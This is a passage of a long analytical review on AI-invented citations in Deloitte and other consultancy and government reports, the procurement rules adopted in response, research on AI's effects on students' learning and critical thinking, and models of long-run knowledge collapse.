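The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a corrected version on 3 October 2025 and described the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Later that month, Deloitte Australia's chief executive apologised, and Deloitte (2025) accepted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". The department replaced the corrected version on 3 February 2026, according to the web page for its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). Some errors evidently remained after the first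 round of corrections, which Deloitte's chief risk officer had directed.

### A health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador

Deloitte's report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador cost more, at just under 1.6 million dollars, according to Paoli (2025) in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*. The province published the 526-page plan in May 2025, when it was short of nurses and doctors. The plan covers virtual care, incentives to keep staff, and the pandemic's effects on health workers.

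*The Independent*, a local news outlet, published its investigation in November, about six months later. It found citations of papers that did not exist, some attributed to real researchers. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, told the outlet that a paper listing her as an author "does not exist" and that she had worked with only three of the six other people named on it. When Paoli wrote, the province had not publicly addressed the errors or explained what checks it made before publishing the plan.

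Some of the invented papers supported analyses of cost-effectiveness, where a source can supply a number as well as authority. Suppose a province pays 100 nurses C$10,000 each to stay, for a total of C$1 million. If ten of them would otherwise have left, the province pays C$100,000 for each extra nurse it keeps. If only two would have left, it pays C$500,000. If the study cited for the number of nurses kept doesn't exist, nobody can tell which figure is closer to the true cost.

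Deloitte Canada said it stood by its recommendations and would make "a small number of citation corrections". It also said it had not used AI to write the report, only to support some of the citations. That may well be true, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know where a number in the cost calculations came from. Deloitte later released a corrected version.

Canadian Accountant reports that in May 2026 the province's accounting body wrote that it could not investigate a professional-standards complaint against Deloitte, because the province had hired Deloitte Inc. rather than Deloitte LLP. The Deloitte name on a report's cover therefore doesn't guarantee that a firm regulated by this body is answerable for the contents, though readers might assume it does.

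### South Africa withdraws a draft policy

South Africa's government published a draft national policy on AI in April 2026 and withdrew it before the end of the month. According to a letter from the civil rights group Article One, cited by iAfrica, AI had invented at least six of the draft's 67 sources. News24 reported that several of the cited journals also did not exist, which a reader could discover without access to any articles.

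Solly Malatsi, the minister responsible, called unverified AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation". He promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance, which suggests that someone had been assigned to check the draft. Malatsi was inferring the cause, whereas Deloitte's letter in the Australian case described what its own staff had done.

iAfrica describes this as the first time a government formally withdrew an official document over AI-invented sources. South Africa's response was stricter than that of Australia or Newfoundland, although the fault was not obviously worse. Withdrawing a draft is easier, however, because no agency has begun to carry it out. In Australia, the employment department had already started work on the urgent actions that Deloitte recommended.

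### Other governments and firms

Similar errors have appeared in an American health report, publications by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and marketing reports from large consultancies. iAfrica describes the government cases. The main accounts of the consultancy cases are The Indian Express on EY, The Irish Times on PwC, and Hale (2026), *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full*, on KPMG.

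| Report | What was wrong | Who found it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Make America Healthy Again report on children's health, May 2025 | Nonexistent studies, wrong authors and journals | Journalists | White House published a revised version within hours |
| ENISA, two reports on cyber threats, 2025 | 26 of 492 footnotes in one report | Researchers at a German university | ENISA admitted the errors |
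| EY Canada, on loyalty programmes | Made-up figures, a nonexistent McKinsey report | GPTZero | EY took it down |
| KPMG, on AI | Content that an AI system had apparently invented | GPTZero | KPMG retracted it |
| PwC Middle East, four reports | Missing pages, sources that did not support the claims, an untraceable paper | GPTZero, with the *Financial Times* verifying | PwC said it was updating some citations |

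Accenture faces a similar accusation. Cawley (2026), in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*, reports as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies. An invented case study is arguably worse than an invented reference, because the case study is itself the evidence.

The 26 faulty ENISA footnotes are about 5% of the total, and South Africa's six invented sources are about 9%. Those shares are far higher than in biomedical journals, but these documents made the news because they were bad. The ENISA figure may also include incorrect footnotes that cite real works.

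In the American report, *The Washington Post* found web addresses containing a marker that people often take as a sign of ChatGPT. One of PwC's links included a tag naming ChatGPT as the referring site. These traces suggest that someone used a chatbot to find a source, but not that a chatbot wrote the surrounding text.

PwC's reports also show that a bad citation doesn't always mean the claim is false. One report cited PwC's own survey, in which 70% of Middle Eastern chief executives expected generative AI to affect their business significantly, but the footnote linked to a news story that never mentions the survey. The survey was real, and only the reference was useless. But another report presented a JPMorgan project as a success for "agentic" AI and cited a teenage blogger with 280 followers. The press had first reported the project in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, so a better source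 might have made the writer doubt the claim.

### Outsiders found the errors

In every case where the finder is known, someone outside the organization that published the report exposed the problem: academics, journalists, a civil rights group or a detection company. In the Deloitte cases, scholars named in the false references helped confirm that the works did not exist, which would have been harder if those scholars had been obscure or dead. Australia's Finance department, which runs the panel of approved consultants, learned of Deloitte's errors from the media, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

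The public cases include only documents that got past internal review. When an editor finds before publication that a cited book doesn't exist, nobody writes about it, so these cases can't show how many other documents review stopped or whether it usually fails.

The errors stood for very different lengths of time. The journalist first asked questions about Deloitte's Australian report seven weeks after its date, and a corrected version appeared six weeks after that. South Africa's draft lasted less than a month. The PwC reports had appeared over the previous two years, so some may have been online for most of that time. Lawyers, journalists and campaigners look for faults in national policies, but few people have a reason to check a brochure about loyalty programmes.

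A false claim can outlast its correction if someone has already copied it into another document. GPTZero's researchers warn that a report by a well-known firm can "poison the well" for later researchers. This is plausible, and AI systems might also repeat the claims, but the accounts of these cases do not show a false claim spreading into later work. Researchers could search later work for the invented titles, but a match would not prove copying, because another chatbot might have invented the same title independently.

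### New sources, same conclusions

Deloitte changed the references in its Australian and Canadian reports but kept the recommendations. In RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of the *Australian Financial Review* article, Rudge argues that the Australian recommendations cannot be trusted because an AI did the core analysis and Deloitte did not originally disclose its method. A department spokesman replied that the substance of the review still stood.

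Rudge is right that readers did not get an honest account of what the report was based on, but his conclusion goes too far. Much of the review rested on interviews, internal documents and analysis of the computer code, none of which depends on whether Crawford's book about Centrelink exists. The department had also agreed to the use of AI tools on the code. If the code analysis was sound, the recommendations based on it could still hold without any of the academic footnotes.

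Whether or not Deloitte's defence holds, readers were wrong about how well the evidence supported the report's conclusions. If removing a source makes no difference to a conclusion, the source was not supporting it, and the original footnote made the conclusion look stronger than it was. If the source did matter, Deloitte needed to reconsider the conclusion before looking for a replacement.

Both sides could settle much of this dispute by listing which interviews, code tests and publications support each recommendation. An independent reviewer could then remove the false sources and judge whether the remaining evidence is enough. The new references alone can't settle that, because Deloitte chose them after it had reached its conclusions.

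### GPTZero's interest and other limits

GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-generated text, so stories about AI errors at famous firms are good advertising for it. This commercial interest is a reason for caution when GPTZero judges that AI wrote a particular passage, which outsiders can't easily verify. It matters less when GPTZero claims that a McKinsey report does not exist, because McKinsey would know whether it published the report. The *Financial Times* also verified GPTZero's findings about PwC.

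GPTZero's commercial interest probably affects which cases people hear about more than whether those cases are real. It has reason to examine well-known firms and publicise embarrassing results, especially if a report is about the responsible use of AI. All of the Big Four have now had such a case, but they have published hundreds of promotional reports on AI in the past few years. Nobody can calculate an error rate from GPTZero's investigations without knowing how many of those reports it checked and found sound.

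The cases also don't measure any change in readers' judgment. Officials may have acted on Deloitte's advice because of the firm's code analysis, its reputation or their own knowledge of the system, without considering the invented book. An experiment could test whether invented references mislead people by giving readers the same claims with real references, invented ones or none, then comparing how much they believe the claims and how often they look up the sources.

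### New rules for contractors

In March 2025, before Deloitte delivered its report, the Australian government published optional contract clauses for services that might involve AI, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327*. After the scandal, it decided to require suppliers on two government-wide panels to declare any planned use of AI. According to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*, the government also planned a clause stating that consultants remain fully responsible for what they deliver, whether or not they use AI.

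The Department of Finance explains in an email about its new forms that agencies must either permit AI or rule it out when they ask for quotes. If an agency permits AI, the supplier must say which systems it will use, how, and with what safeguards. The contract then limits the supplier to approved systems and requires it to check their output and keep detailed records. The department's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) shows that the forms still included AI clauses in July 2026. It also tells agencies to consider that excluding AI could make projects slower and more expensive.

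Newfoundland and Labrador now requires bidders to disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning", iAfrica reports. The province can also assess AI-related risks at any time before or after it awards a contract.

Disclosure of intended uses might not have prevented the Australian errors. Deloitte had told its client about the AI tools for analysing code, but the errors came from using AI to prepare citations. A firm can describe its plans truthfully in a bid and still have an employee use a chatbot for footnotes later. Deloitte also had an internal disclosure policy and review procedures, and staff followed neither. The Australian clauses improve on this mainly by making such failures a breach of contract and requiring records that a client could inspect.

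Checking the references would expose invented sources whether or not anyone disclosed AI use. Deloitte's two Australian documents together had about 185 footnotes. If each took five minutes to check, which is a guess, one person could confirm that the sources exist in about 15 hours, a small expense on an A$440,000 contract. Checking that each source supports the claim would take much longer, but a client could limit that to the footnotes behind the main recommendations.

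There is no good evidence yet that the new rules work. The Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), a briefing for a parliamentary hearing, notes that three reports to the Senate recorded no breaches of the code of conduct for suppliers. But those reports cover only consultancy contracts worth at least A$2 million, and Deloitte's welfare review cost less than a quarter of that. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) says that Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers in December 2025.

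A government could test its rules by looking up every reference in a random sample of consultants' reports from before and after the change. The sample would need to include reports whose authors declared no AI use, since the rules are most likely to miss undeclared use. The audit would also give an estimate of how common invented sources are in the reports that governments buy, which the newspaper cases cannot provide.

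## Studies of teaching material, learning and critical thinking

People usually learn to spot doubtful sources by practising, often at school. AI could reduce that practice if teachers use AI-written lessons that have students memorise facts but rarely evaluate them, or if students leave the evaluating to a chatbot.

People can get less practice at judging claims without becoming worse at it. If a student has a chatbot write three of her five history essays, she gets less practice than her classmates. If she then writes a worse exam essay on her own than she otherwise would have, she also performs worse without the tool. If she is still behind after another year of writing her own essays, she has a lasting loss of ability. Surveys can suggest that people practise less, and experiments have found worse performance without the tool. A lasting loss would take years to establish, and ChatGPT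 has been public for less than four years.

### What AI-written lessons ask students to do

In *Civic Education in the Age of AI* (2025), Trust, Maloy and colleagues had ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot write 310 lesson plans for the eighth-grade civics curriculum in Massachusetts. They sorted the plans' 2,230 activities by Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of thinking skills that many teachers use.

| Level | What students do | Activities | Share |
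|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | Recall facts, listen to a presentation | 1,010 | 45% |
| Understand | Explain ideas | 462 | 21% |
| Apply | Use information in a new situation | 545 | 24% |
| Analyze | Draw connections between ideas | 85 | 4% |
| Evaluate | Justify a position or decision | 31 | 1% |
| Create | Produce something original | 98 | 4% |

About 33 activities asked students to recall something for every one that asked them to evaluate something. (The paper gives the share for evaluation as 2%, but 31 of 2,230 is 1.4%.) The three highest levels made up only 7% of the activities in the lesson itself and 25% of the homework and extension activities, and homework is the easiest work to hand to a chatbot.

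Readers need to remember some facts about a subject to notice a wrong claim about it, but recalling facts gives students no practice at weighing evidence. In mathematics, tasks that require reasoning also lead to more robust learning than memorising does, according to research cited in *Baseline Performance of AI Tools in Classifying Cognitive Demand of Mathematical Tasks* (2026).

The plans gave students few rival views to compare. One had groups study different political protests but offered no guidance on how the various people involved saw them. The plans also followed much the same sequence whether the topic was the branches of government or the role of protest.

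The 45% is a share of activities, not class time, so a two-minute warm-up question counts as much as a half-hour mock trial, and most plans open with a warm-up. The coding also seems strict. Gemini suggested several extension tasks for a lesson on British influences, including a persuasive essay for or against one of those influences. The researchers coded such groups by their most demanding task and coded this one as analysis, but by their own definition, an essay that defends a position looks more like evaluation.

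The researchers kept their prompts simple because most of the ten teachers they consulted would have done the same. Asking for a "highly interactive" lesson reduced the recall share in Gemini's plans from 61% to 43%, but it didn't increase the share at the higher levels of Bloom's taxonomy. Maloy and Trust told Education Week (2025) that teachers could instead ask for the taxonomy's highest levels by name, or have a chatbot suggest improvements to a plan they wrote themselves.

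The chatbots in this study date from 2024 and have since been replaced by their makers. The same pattern appears in *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025), where most of the objectives in 15 physics plans involved remembering and understanding. It also recommends that teachers explicitly ask for more demanding objectives. If this works, the shortage of objectives that require students to evaluate has more to do with what teachers request than with what models can write.

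Many teachers don't ask AI for a whole lesson. *How K-12 Educators Use AI* (2025) reports that, on one AI platform for teachers, they asked for an entire lesson plan in 13.5% of conversations and for help designing or adjusting a classroom activity in 44.7%. A teacher who adds an AI-written quiz to her own lesson may still have students debate the evidence.

### Whether people write more demanding lessons

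Trust and colleagues did not code any human-written lesson plans, so we can't tell from their figures whether AI made civics lessons less demanding. Teachers pressed for time were already downloading lessons from sites such as Teachers Pay Teachers, and earlier studies rated much of that material low to moderate in quality. Trust and colleagues also cite a 1999 study in which first-year teachers often set objectives at the lowest level of thinking.

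Two studies that compared AI-written lesson plans with human ones had conflicting results. In *Bots and Beginners*, Kessner and Kaka (2025) had ten teacher educators rate three AI-written social studies plans and three by trainee teachers, without knowing which were which. The AI plans scored higher for clarity, structure and use of inquiry. In their comments, however, the raters often called that inquiry superficial or formulaic, and some of the trainees' plans went deeper into primary sources and historical complexity. In a music education study by Cooper, cited in *GenAITEd Ghana* (2026), human plans scored higher overall, although teachers struggled to tell them from AI ones.

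Six plans are too few to support a firm conclusion, and trainees' plans are a low standard for comparison. It would be better to code experienced teachers' plans for the same 53 topics in the same way. Researchers would also need to record what happens in class, since an experienced teacher may write "discuss the Articles of Confederation" and then run a demanding debate.

There is less research on AI-written textbooks. In *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (2025), Google researchers had a model rewrite textbook material to suit each student's school year and interests, and add quizzes. In a trial with 60 teenagers, those who used the AI version scored 78% on a test a few days later, compared with 67% for those who read the original in an ordinary digital reader. Google was testing its own product, and the quizzes may explain much of the gain, because quizzes help people remember material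 whether or not an AI writes them. The study is still evidence that AI-written material can help students remember more, but it doesn't show whether they got better at questioning what they read.

### Test results after the tool is gone

*Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known learning trial. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics in class in late 2023, then took an exam without help. Some practised with their books and notes, some with a standard chatbot running GPT-4, and some with a tutor version of the same model. The researchers had given the tutor the correct solutions and common mistakes, and told it to offer hints instead of answers.

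| Practised with | Score in practice | Score in the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | About the same |

The percentages are relative to students who had only their books and notes. If those students averaged 50 marks in the exam, a 17% drop would mean an average of 41.5. Many students with the standard chatbot just asked it for the answers. They didn't think they had learned less, so they had no reason to change how they used it.

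The researchers assigned classes to the three conditions at random, so this is strong evidence of worse performance without the tool. It doesn't show that students lost an ability, because they had just met the material and learned less of it than their classmates did, and the exam came straight after practice. The tutor prevented most of the harm, but it didn't produce better exam results than books and notes, despite the very large gain in practice scores.

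GPT-4 got the problems right only about half the time in this trial. Current models rarely fail at school mathematics, so students in a repeat of the trial would probably get higher practice scores. The exam deficit might well be the same, because correct answers are just as easy to copy.

A trial from January 2026 found a similar loss among adults. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin had 52 software developers complete a task with a programming library that was new to them, then take a quiz. Developers with an AI assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need when supervising an AI system. Developers who asked the assistant about concepts did better than those who had it write everything, but they chose how to use it, so they may already have been more eager to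 learn. The study was published by Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, and the result goes against its commercial interest.

AI can also help people learn. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin and colleagues, 2025) tested a carefully designed AI tutor with 194 Harvard physics students, who learned more from it in less time than they did in class. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which students who used AI-written practice questions got better final exam scores than those who didn't. In another study it cites, retention was 89% with exposure to such questions and 73% without it. Keen students may be more likely to do extra questions, which could explain part of these differences.

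In *The text is not the product*, Herzog (2026) argues that a university humanities course exists to form students who can think, so it is a fallacy to think AI lets them learn faster. Kenny Easwaran, in a reply, agrees about students who have AI write their assignments, but thinks others could learn faster by discussing a subject with it or explaining the subject to a chatbot that raises objections. The trials mostly support Easwaran. Students learned less when they could get finished answers, and did as well or better with systems that made them work. He adds that students rarely use AI this way on their own, and the Turkish students with the standard chatbot didn't.

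### Summaries and web searches

Quattrociocchi and colleagues' idea of epistemia predicts that people evaluate less when they get one finished answer than when they compare several documents. Melumad and Yun (2025) come close to testing this in *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning*. In seven experiments with a total of 10,462 participants, people learned about an everyday subject, such as planting a vegetable garden, from either an AI summary or web links, then wrote advice for someone else.

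People who had read the summaries felt they had learned less deeply and felt less personally invested in the advice they gave. Their advice was less detailed and less original, and other people were less inclined to follow it. These differences appeared even when the core facts were the same in both conditions, so they weren't simply due to facts missing from the summaries. Adding links to the summaries didn't remove the difference in how deeply people felt they had learned.

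This is probably because someone with six web pages has to decide which ones matter and how they fit together, and so remembers more. But a summary also saves time, so a fairer test for busy people would give both groups 20 minutes and let those with summaries use the remaining time to ask further questions. The experiments also measured the depth of people's knowledge and not whether they could spot a false claim, so they support only part of the epistemia theory.

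The effect of a summary probably depends on how well the reader can follow the original. Al-Refai and colleagues cite a study by Etkin and colleagues in which people who were already good at comprehension understood AI summaries less accurately than the original texts, possibly because the summaries left out important details. Google's text simplifier, by contrast, helped readers with difficult passages outside their field.

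### Brain activity while writing

Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) drew wide attention with *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They had 54 adults in the Boston area write short essays in three sessions, using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. While the participants wrote, the researchers recorded their brain activity by EEG, which uses electrodes on the scalp. Connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain moves together, was strongest in people who wrote without tools and weakest in those who used ChatGPT.

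After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote anything from the essay they had just handed in, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. This is the study's easiest result to interpret, because people remember little of a text they didn't compose. An author who can't remember her own argument is less able to defend or correct it.

The EEG results are harder to interpret. We would expect lower connectivity if people were doing less work on an easier task, and it doesn't mean that anything is wrong with their brains. Kosmyna's group asked journalists not to describe the findings as brain damage. In a published comment, Stankovic and colleagues (2026) criticise the study's small sample, EEG analysis, inconsistent reporting and lack of transparency.

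The claim that AI leaves a "cognitive debt" relies largely on a fourth session, in which 18 participants returned and swapped conditions. Participants who had used ChatGPT in earlier sessions and now wrote alone had weaker brain connectivity than people who had written alone all along. But only nine people made that switch. This was their first unaided essay in the study, while the others had already written three, so the difference could come from the other group's practice rather than harm to the ChatGPT users. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to test everyone writing alone at the start and again some weeks after the last session with AI.

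### Why surveys cannot show a decline

Much of the concern about critical thinking comes from surveys. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in themselves reported more. The workers also described shifting from working problems out to checking and combining what the AI produced.

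People's reports of their own effort can't show that their ability has declined. A worker may think less about a routine email because the task has become easier, and still think hard about a contract. Even if she now thinks less about everything, she may still reason as well as before, and only a test without AI could show whether she does.

Other surveys do include a test, but give it only once. Al-Refai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gerlich in which people who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking. An invented example shows how this could happen without anyone's ability changing. Take 100 strong reasoners who score 80 and 100 weak ones who score 60, and suppose that 30 of the strong and 70 of the weak use AI heavily. The averages are then

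heavy users: 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 60 = 66

light users: 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 = 74.

Heavy users of AI could score eight points lower even if AI had affected nobody, because people who find reasoning difficult plausibly look for help more often. A single survey would show the same gap if AI does weaken reasoning.

Researchers can learn more by measuring the same people before and after they start using AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) did this with experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help detect growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. This is closer to evidence of a lost skill than anything in the surveys. However, the patients differed between the two periods, the doctors' workload had grown, and nobody checked whether the skill came back. Looking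 for growths on a screen is also very different from judging an argument.

In *From Substitution to Scaffolding*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) analysed 49 essays by International Baccalaureate students in Switzerland on whether AI changes what it means to learn. In 39 of them (80%), the student linked reliance on AI to less thinking, and 8 described ways it could deepen thinking. About half asked for AI that supports their thinking, for example by asking questions or holding back the answer. The essays show what these students believe, or at least what they chose to argue for school, and the researchers don't claim that they represent students elsewhere.

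How students use AI is more worrying than what they say about it. *AI in Education Beyond Learning Outcomes* (2026), an earlier review by the same group, cites a survey of 1,200 young adults in which the most common use of AI was starting papers and projects (49%).

### A better text and a weaker judge

In *Writing Is Not Thinking*, Fourie (2026), an economist at Stellenbosch University, argues that scholarly writing produces a manuscript now and better judgment later, and that AI can improve the manuscript while weakening the judgment. Fourie thinks starting is the part of writing that authors should keep for themselves.

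AI can improve a manuscript by letting its author try more versions of an argument. An author with 40 hours can try five versions if each takes seven hours to draft and one to check against the evidence. If AI cuts drafting to one hour, she can try 20. Even if drafting took no time, she could check only 40. Authors who write slowly in a second language gain most.

Fourie treats judgment as a stock of skill that fades with disuse and grows with practice. In simplified form,

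J(next year) = (1 − δ) × J(this year) + L,

where J is judgment, δ is the share that fades each year, and L is what practice adds. Practice includes putting a problem into words, revising, checking sources and getting criticism. Suppose, with invented figures, that a historian's judgment is 100, 10% fades each year, and her usual work adds 10, so she stays at 100. If AI drafts her arguments and her practice adds only 4, she falls to 94 after one year and 88.6 after two, and eventually approaches 40. If an AI critic instead makes her revise more, so that practice adds 12, she rises towards 120.

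With these figures, the loss is reversible, because she would move back towards 100 if she resumed her old practice. It is unknown whether real judgment recovers like this. Judgment may also take longer to build the first time than to rebuild, which would make the risk greater for students than for established scholars.

An AI-generated first draft can also distort the choice between explanations. Fourie imagines a historian with a document that the standard account can't explain. If she starts by asking a model for a draft, she will probably get a clear version of the standard account, and she may then favour ideas that resemble it. Suppose her own explanation deserves a score of 7 and the standard one a 6. If she gives the standard one 2 extra points because it resembles the draft, she will choose it, and polishing it won't correct that mistake.

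An AI draft also gives an author an excuse to stop. If she makes no effort, she now has a plausible manuscript instead of a blank page. Suppose another attempt would take 10 units of effort today and bring 15 units of benefit later. The attempt is worth making, but an author who values later benefits at only 60% counts those 15 units as 9, which is less than the effort required, so she accepts the draft.

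Fourie therefore proposes that before asking AI for any prose, authors note down in their own words the question, the main claim, the evidence, the causal story and what remains uncertain. The notes don't need to be well written, because their purpose is to give the author something to compare with the AI's version. AI can then improve the language and criticise the argument, and the author checks the result against the sources. A second-language author who worked this way would get most of the help she needs without leaving the reasoning to AI.

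The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Fourie relies on Bastani and colleagues' trial for the claim that results can improve with assistance while unaided ability suffers, but the trial tested school mathematics. He also cites an analysis of 56 school experiments in which writing about a subject modestly improved learning of it, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Those experiments don't separate the benefit of writing a first draft from that of revising it or getting feedback.

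No study has tested whether a generated draft shifts scholars towards its framing. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), who gave 2,582 people a writing assistant that favoured one side of a public issue. On a five-point scale, those who saw its suggestions were about 0.4 points closer to the favoured side than people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as fixed text changed people's views less. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced, and warnings made no measurable difference.

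Writing your own account first may not protect you much. In an experiment by Barron and Fries (2025), advisers told persuasive stories about data that the listeners could also see. When listeners reasoned privately beforehand, the advisers' influence fell only slightly, possibly by chance. Fourie admits that this counts against his proposal. The advisers had something to gain, though, and a few minutes of private thought is less preparation than writing an account of one's own research. Beginners may learn more from studying a worked example than from struggling alone, so writing first suits scholars better than first-year students.

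Fourie says the harms he describes would be small if authors who start from a generated draft later do just as well without AI as those who get help only after their own attempt, and don't stick more closely to the draft's framing. Researchers could test this within a university term. Fourie discloses that he used several AI models to draft and revise his own article, among other tasks, but not whether he wrote his own account first.

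### Teaching people to judge AI output

Students have standards for judging what AI gives them. Lee and Yu (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Use AI Critically?*, had 44 education students use a chatbot for a course project, accept or adapt its suggestions, and explain why. The students' reasons fell under eight criteria: accuracy, completeness, relevance to the task, fit with the audience, practicality, creativity, fairness, and ethics.

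The list records what students think about but doesn't measure how well they judge. Lee and Yu count the comment that the chatbot "explained the concept well" under accuracy. A student who is still learning a concept can tell whether an explanation is clear, but often not whether it is correct, so she may mistake a clear explanation for a correct one. The chatbot also asked for a reason each time, and students who aren't asked may not think of one.

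Students who adapted AI suggestions scored 1.61 for how well they evaluated information, and those who accepted them scored 1.44, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee and Yu conclude that changing AI output isn't necessarily more critical than accepting it. That makes sense, because a student can accept a good suggestion for good reasons, or change a bad one without noticing what is wrong with it. But the data support the conclusion only weakly, because with 16 students in one group and 28 in the other, the true difference could be anything from about 0.6 points in favour of those who accepted suggestions to 0.9 in favour of those who adapted them.

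Designers can make people check an AI's advice more without teaching them anything. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, used interfaces that forced people to think before relying on an AI's advice about nutrition. Participants followed wrong advice less often, but they disliked these interfaces, and some benefited more than others. The improvement may have disappeared once the interface was removed, so a school that wants students to judge claims on their own needs teaching with lasting effects.

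Schools can probably teach students to check AI-written material, judging by research on websites. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg et al., 2022) studied 499 high-school students. Some had six lessons in leaving an unfamiliar site quickly to find out what other sources say about it, as professional fact-checkers do. They improved more at judging online sources than students in ordinary classes.

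The same habit would expose most invented references. It would help less with a summary that omits a real study's limitations, since the student would also have to read and understand the study. A trial of lessons on AI output should therefore include both kinds of error. It should also include plenty of accurate answers, or students could get full marks by distrusting everything. Students should be tested again several months later, without reminders.

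## Models of the long-run effect on shared knowledge

AI-assisted text has been common only since 2023, so nobody has yet been able to track how many years of relying on it affect people's judgment. Economists and computer scientists have instead built mathematical models. They make assumptions about what people want and what an AI system gives them, then work out what follows over many rounds or generations. These models can show that a decline is possible and what it depends on, but researchers need evidence to tell whether the assumptions hold.

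### When the typical answer costs less

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, starts from language models' tendency to give typical answers. The Decoder reports his example of a user who asks what causes inflation and gets the answer "monetary policy". This answer leaves out the rival schools of economics, so the user can't tell that economists disagree, even though the model hasn't made anything up. Peterson asks what happens to a whole community's knowledge when such answers are easier to get than those from a proper search.

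He represents the truth about a subject as a bell-shaped distribution (a Student's t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom), with common views in the middle and unusual ones in the tails. In each of 100 rounds, 25 people can pay full price for a random draw from the whole distribution, which stands for reading the book or going to the archive. They can instead pay less for an AI draw, which comes only from the middle, or do nothing. In the default version, AI draws come from within 0.75 standard deviations of the mean. On a normal bell curve that is the middle 55%, so AI draws would miss nearly half of the distribution.

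Public knowledge is a smooth curve fitted to the 100 most recent draws, whatever their source. Peterson measures its distance from the truth with the Hellinger distance,

H(p, q) = (1/√2) × √( ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx ),

which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. A person's reward depends on how much her draw improves the public curve:

I = H(before her draw) − H(after it).

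Nobody knows in advance what a draw will be worth, so people estimate the value *v* of each kind of draw and revise the estimate after every round:

v(now) = v(before) + η × (I − v(before)).

Here η is the learning rate. If η is 0.05 and people who valued full draws at 0.02 see one worth 0.10, their estimate rises only to 0.024. (The paper prints the two terms in the bracket in the opposite order, which is probably a misprint because it would move estimates away from what people observed.) Every ten rounds a new generation arrives and assumes that the current public curve is the whole truth.

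After nine generations, public knowledge was 0.09 from the truth when AI draws had no price advantage, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were half price. Peterson describes the last two distances as 2.3 and 3.2 times the first, but 0.40 is more than four times 0.09.

Collapse isn't inevitable in this model, because neglected views become more valuable and people who notice will pay to find them. The faster people learn this, the closer public knowledge stays to the truth, even with a fairly large discount. The discount does little harm if the AI's output covers two standard deviations instead of 0.75. If no new generation mistakes the public curve for the whole truth, the community's knowledge loses some of its tails and then stays stable.

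The cut-off at 0.75 is a guess, and Peterson says the distribution itself is only a metaphor. His evidence that models underproduce unusual answers includes a test in which two small models listed languages. They named Italian 508 times and a sign language once, although sign languages have slightly more users in total. Those users are spread over many different sign languages, so the comparison is less fair than it looks, and both models are now very old. The rescue mechanism may also be too optimistic, because people in the model see what every kind of draw turned out to be worth, while readers seldom learn what a summary left out.

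### What people learn for themselves and leave for others

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) reach a more pessimistic result in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, which models AI advice as accurate. The working paper is purely theoretical and has not been peer-reviewed.

In one model, general knowledge, such as how a disease works, is separate from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who studies a hard case learns about her patient and, as a by-product, a little about the disease. What she learns about the patient helps her directly, while what she learns about the disease mostly helps other doctors. If an AI system gives her accurate advice about the patient, she has less reason to study the case, and other doctors lose what she would have learned about the disease.

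In the model, *X* is the precision of general knowledge (one divided by its variance, so higher means people know more) and *Y* is the precision of what a person knows about her own case:

Y = Y₀ + λe + τ,

where Y₀ is what she knew already, *e* is her effort, λ is how much she learns per unit of effort, and τ is the accuracy of the AI advice. With precision *p*, her chance of being close enough to the truth is G(p) = 2Φ(√p) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Her payoff is

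a·G(X) + b·G(X)·G(Y) − e^α/α.

General knowledge alone is worth *a*, having both kinds adds *b*, and the last term is the burden of effort, with α above 1. Effort brings a larger benefit when general knowledge is good, because the middle term multiplies the two kinds of knowledge, and a smaller benefit when AI has already made *Y* high.

General knowledge then changes according to

1/X(next) = 1/(X + ke) + Σ²,

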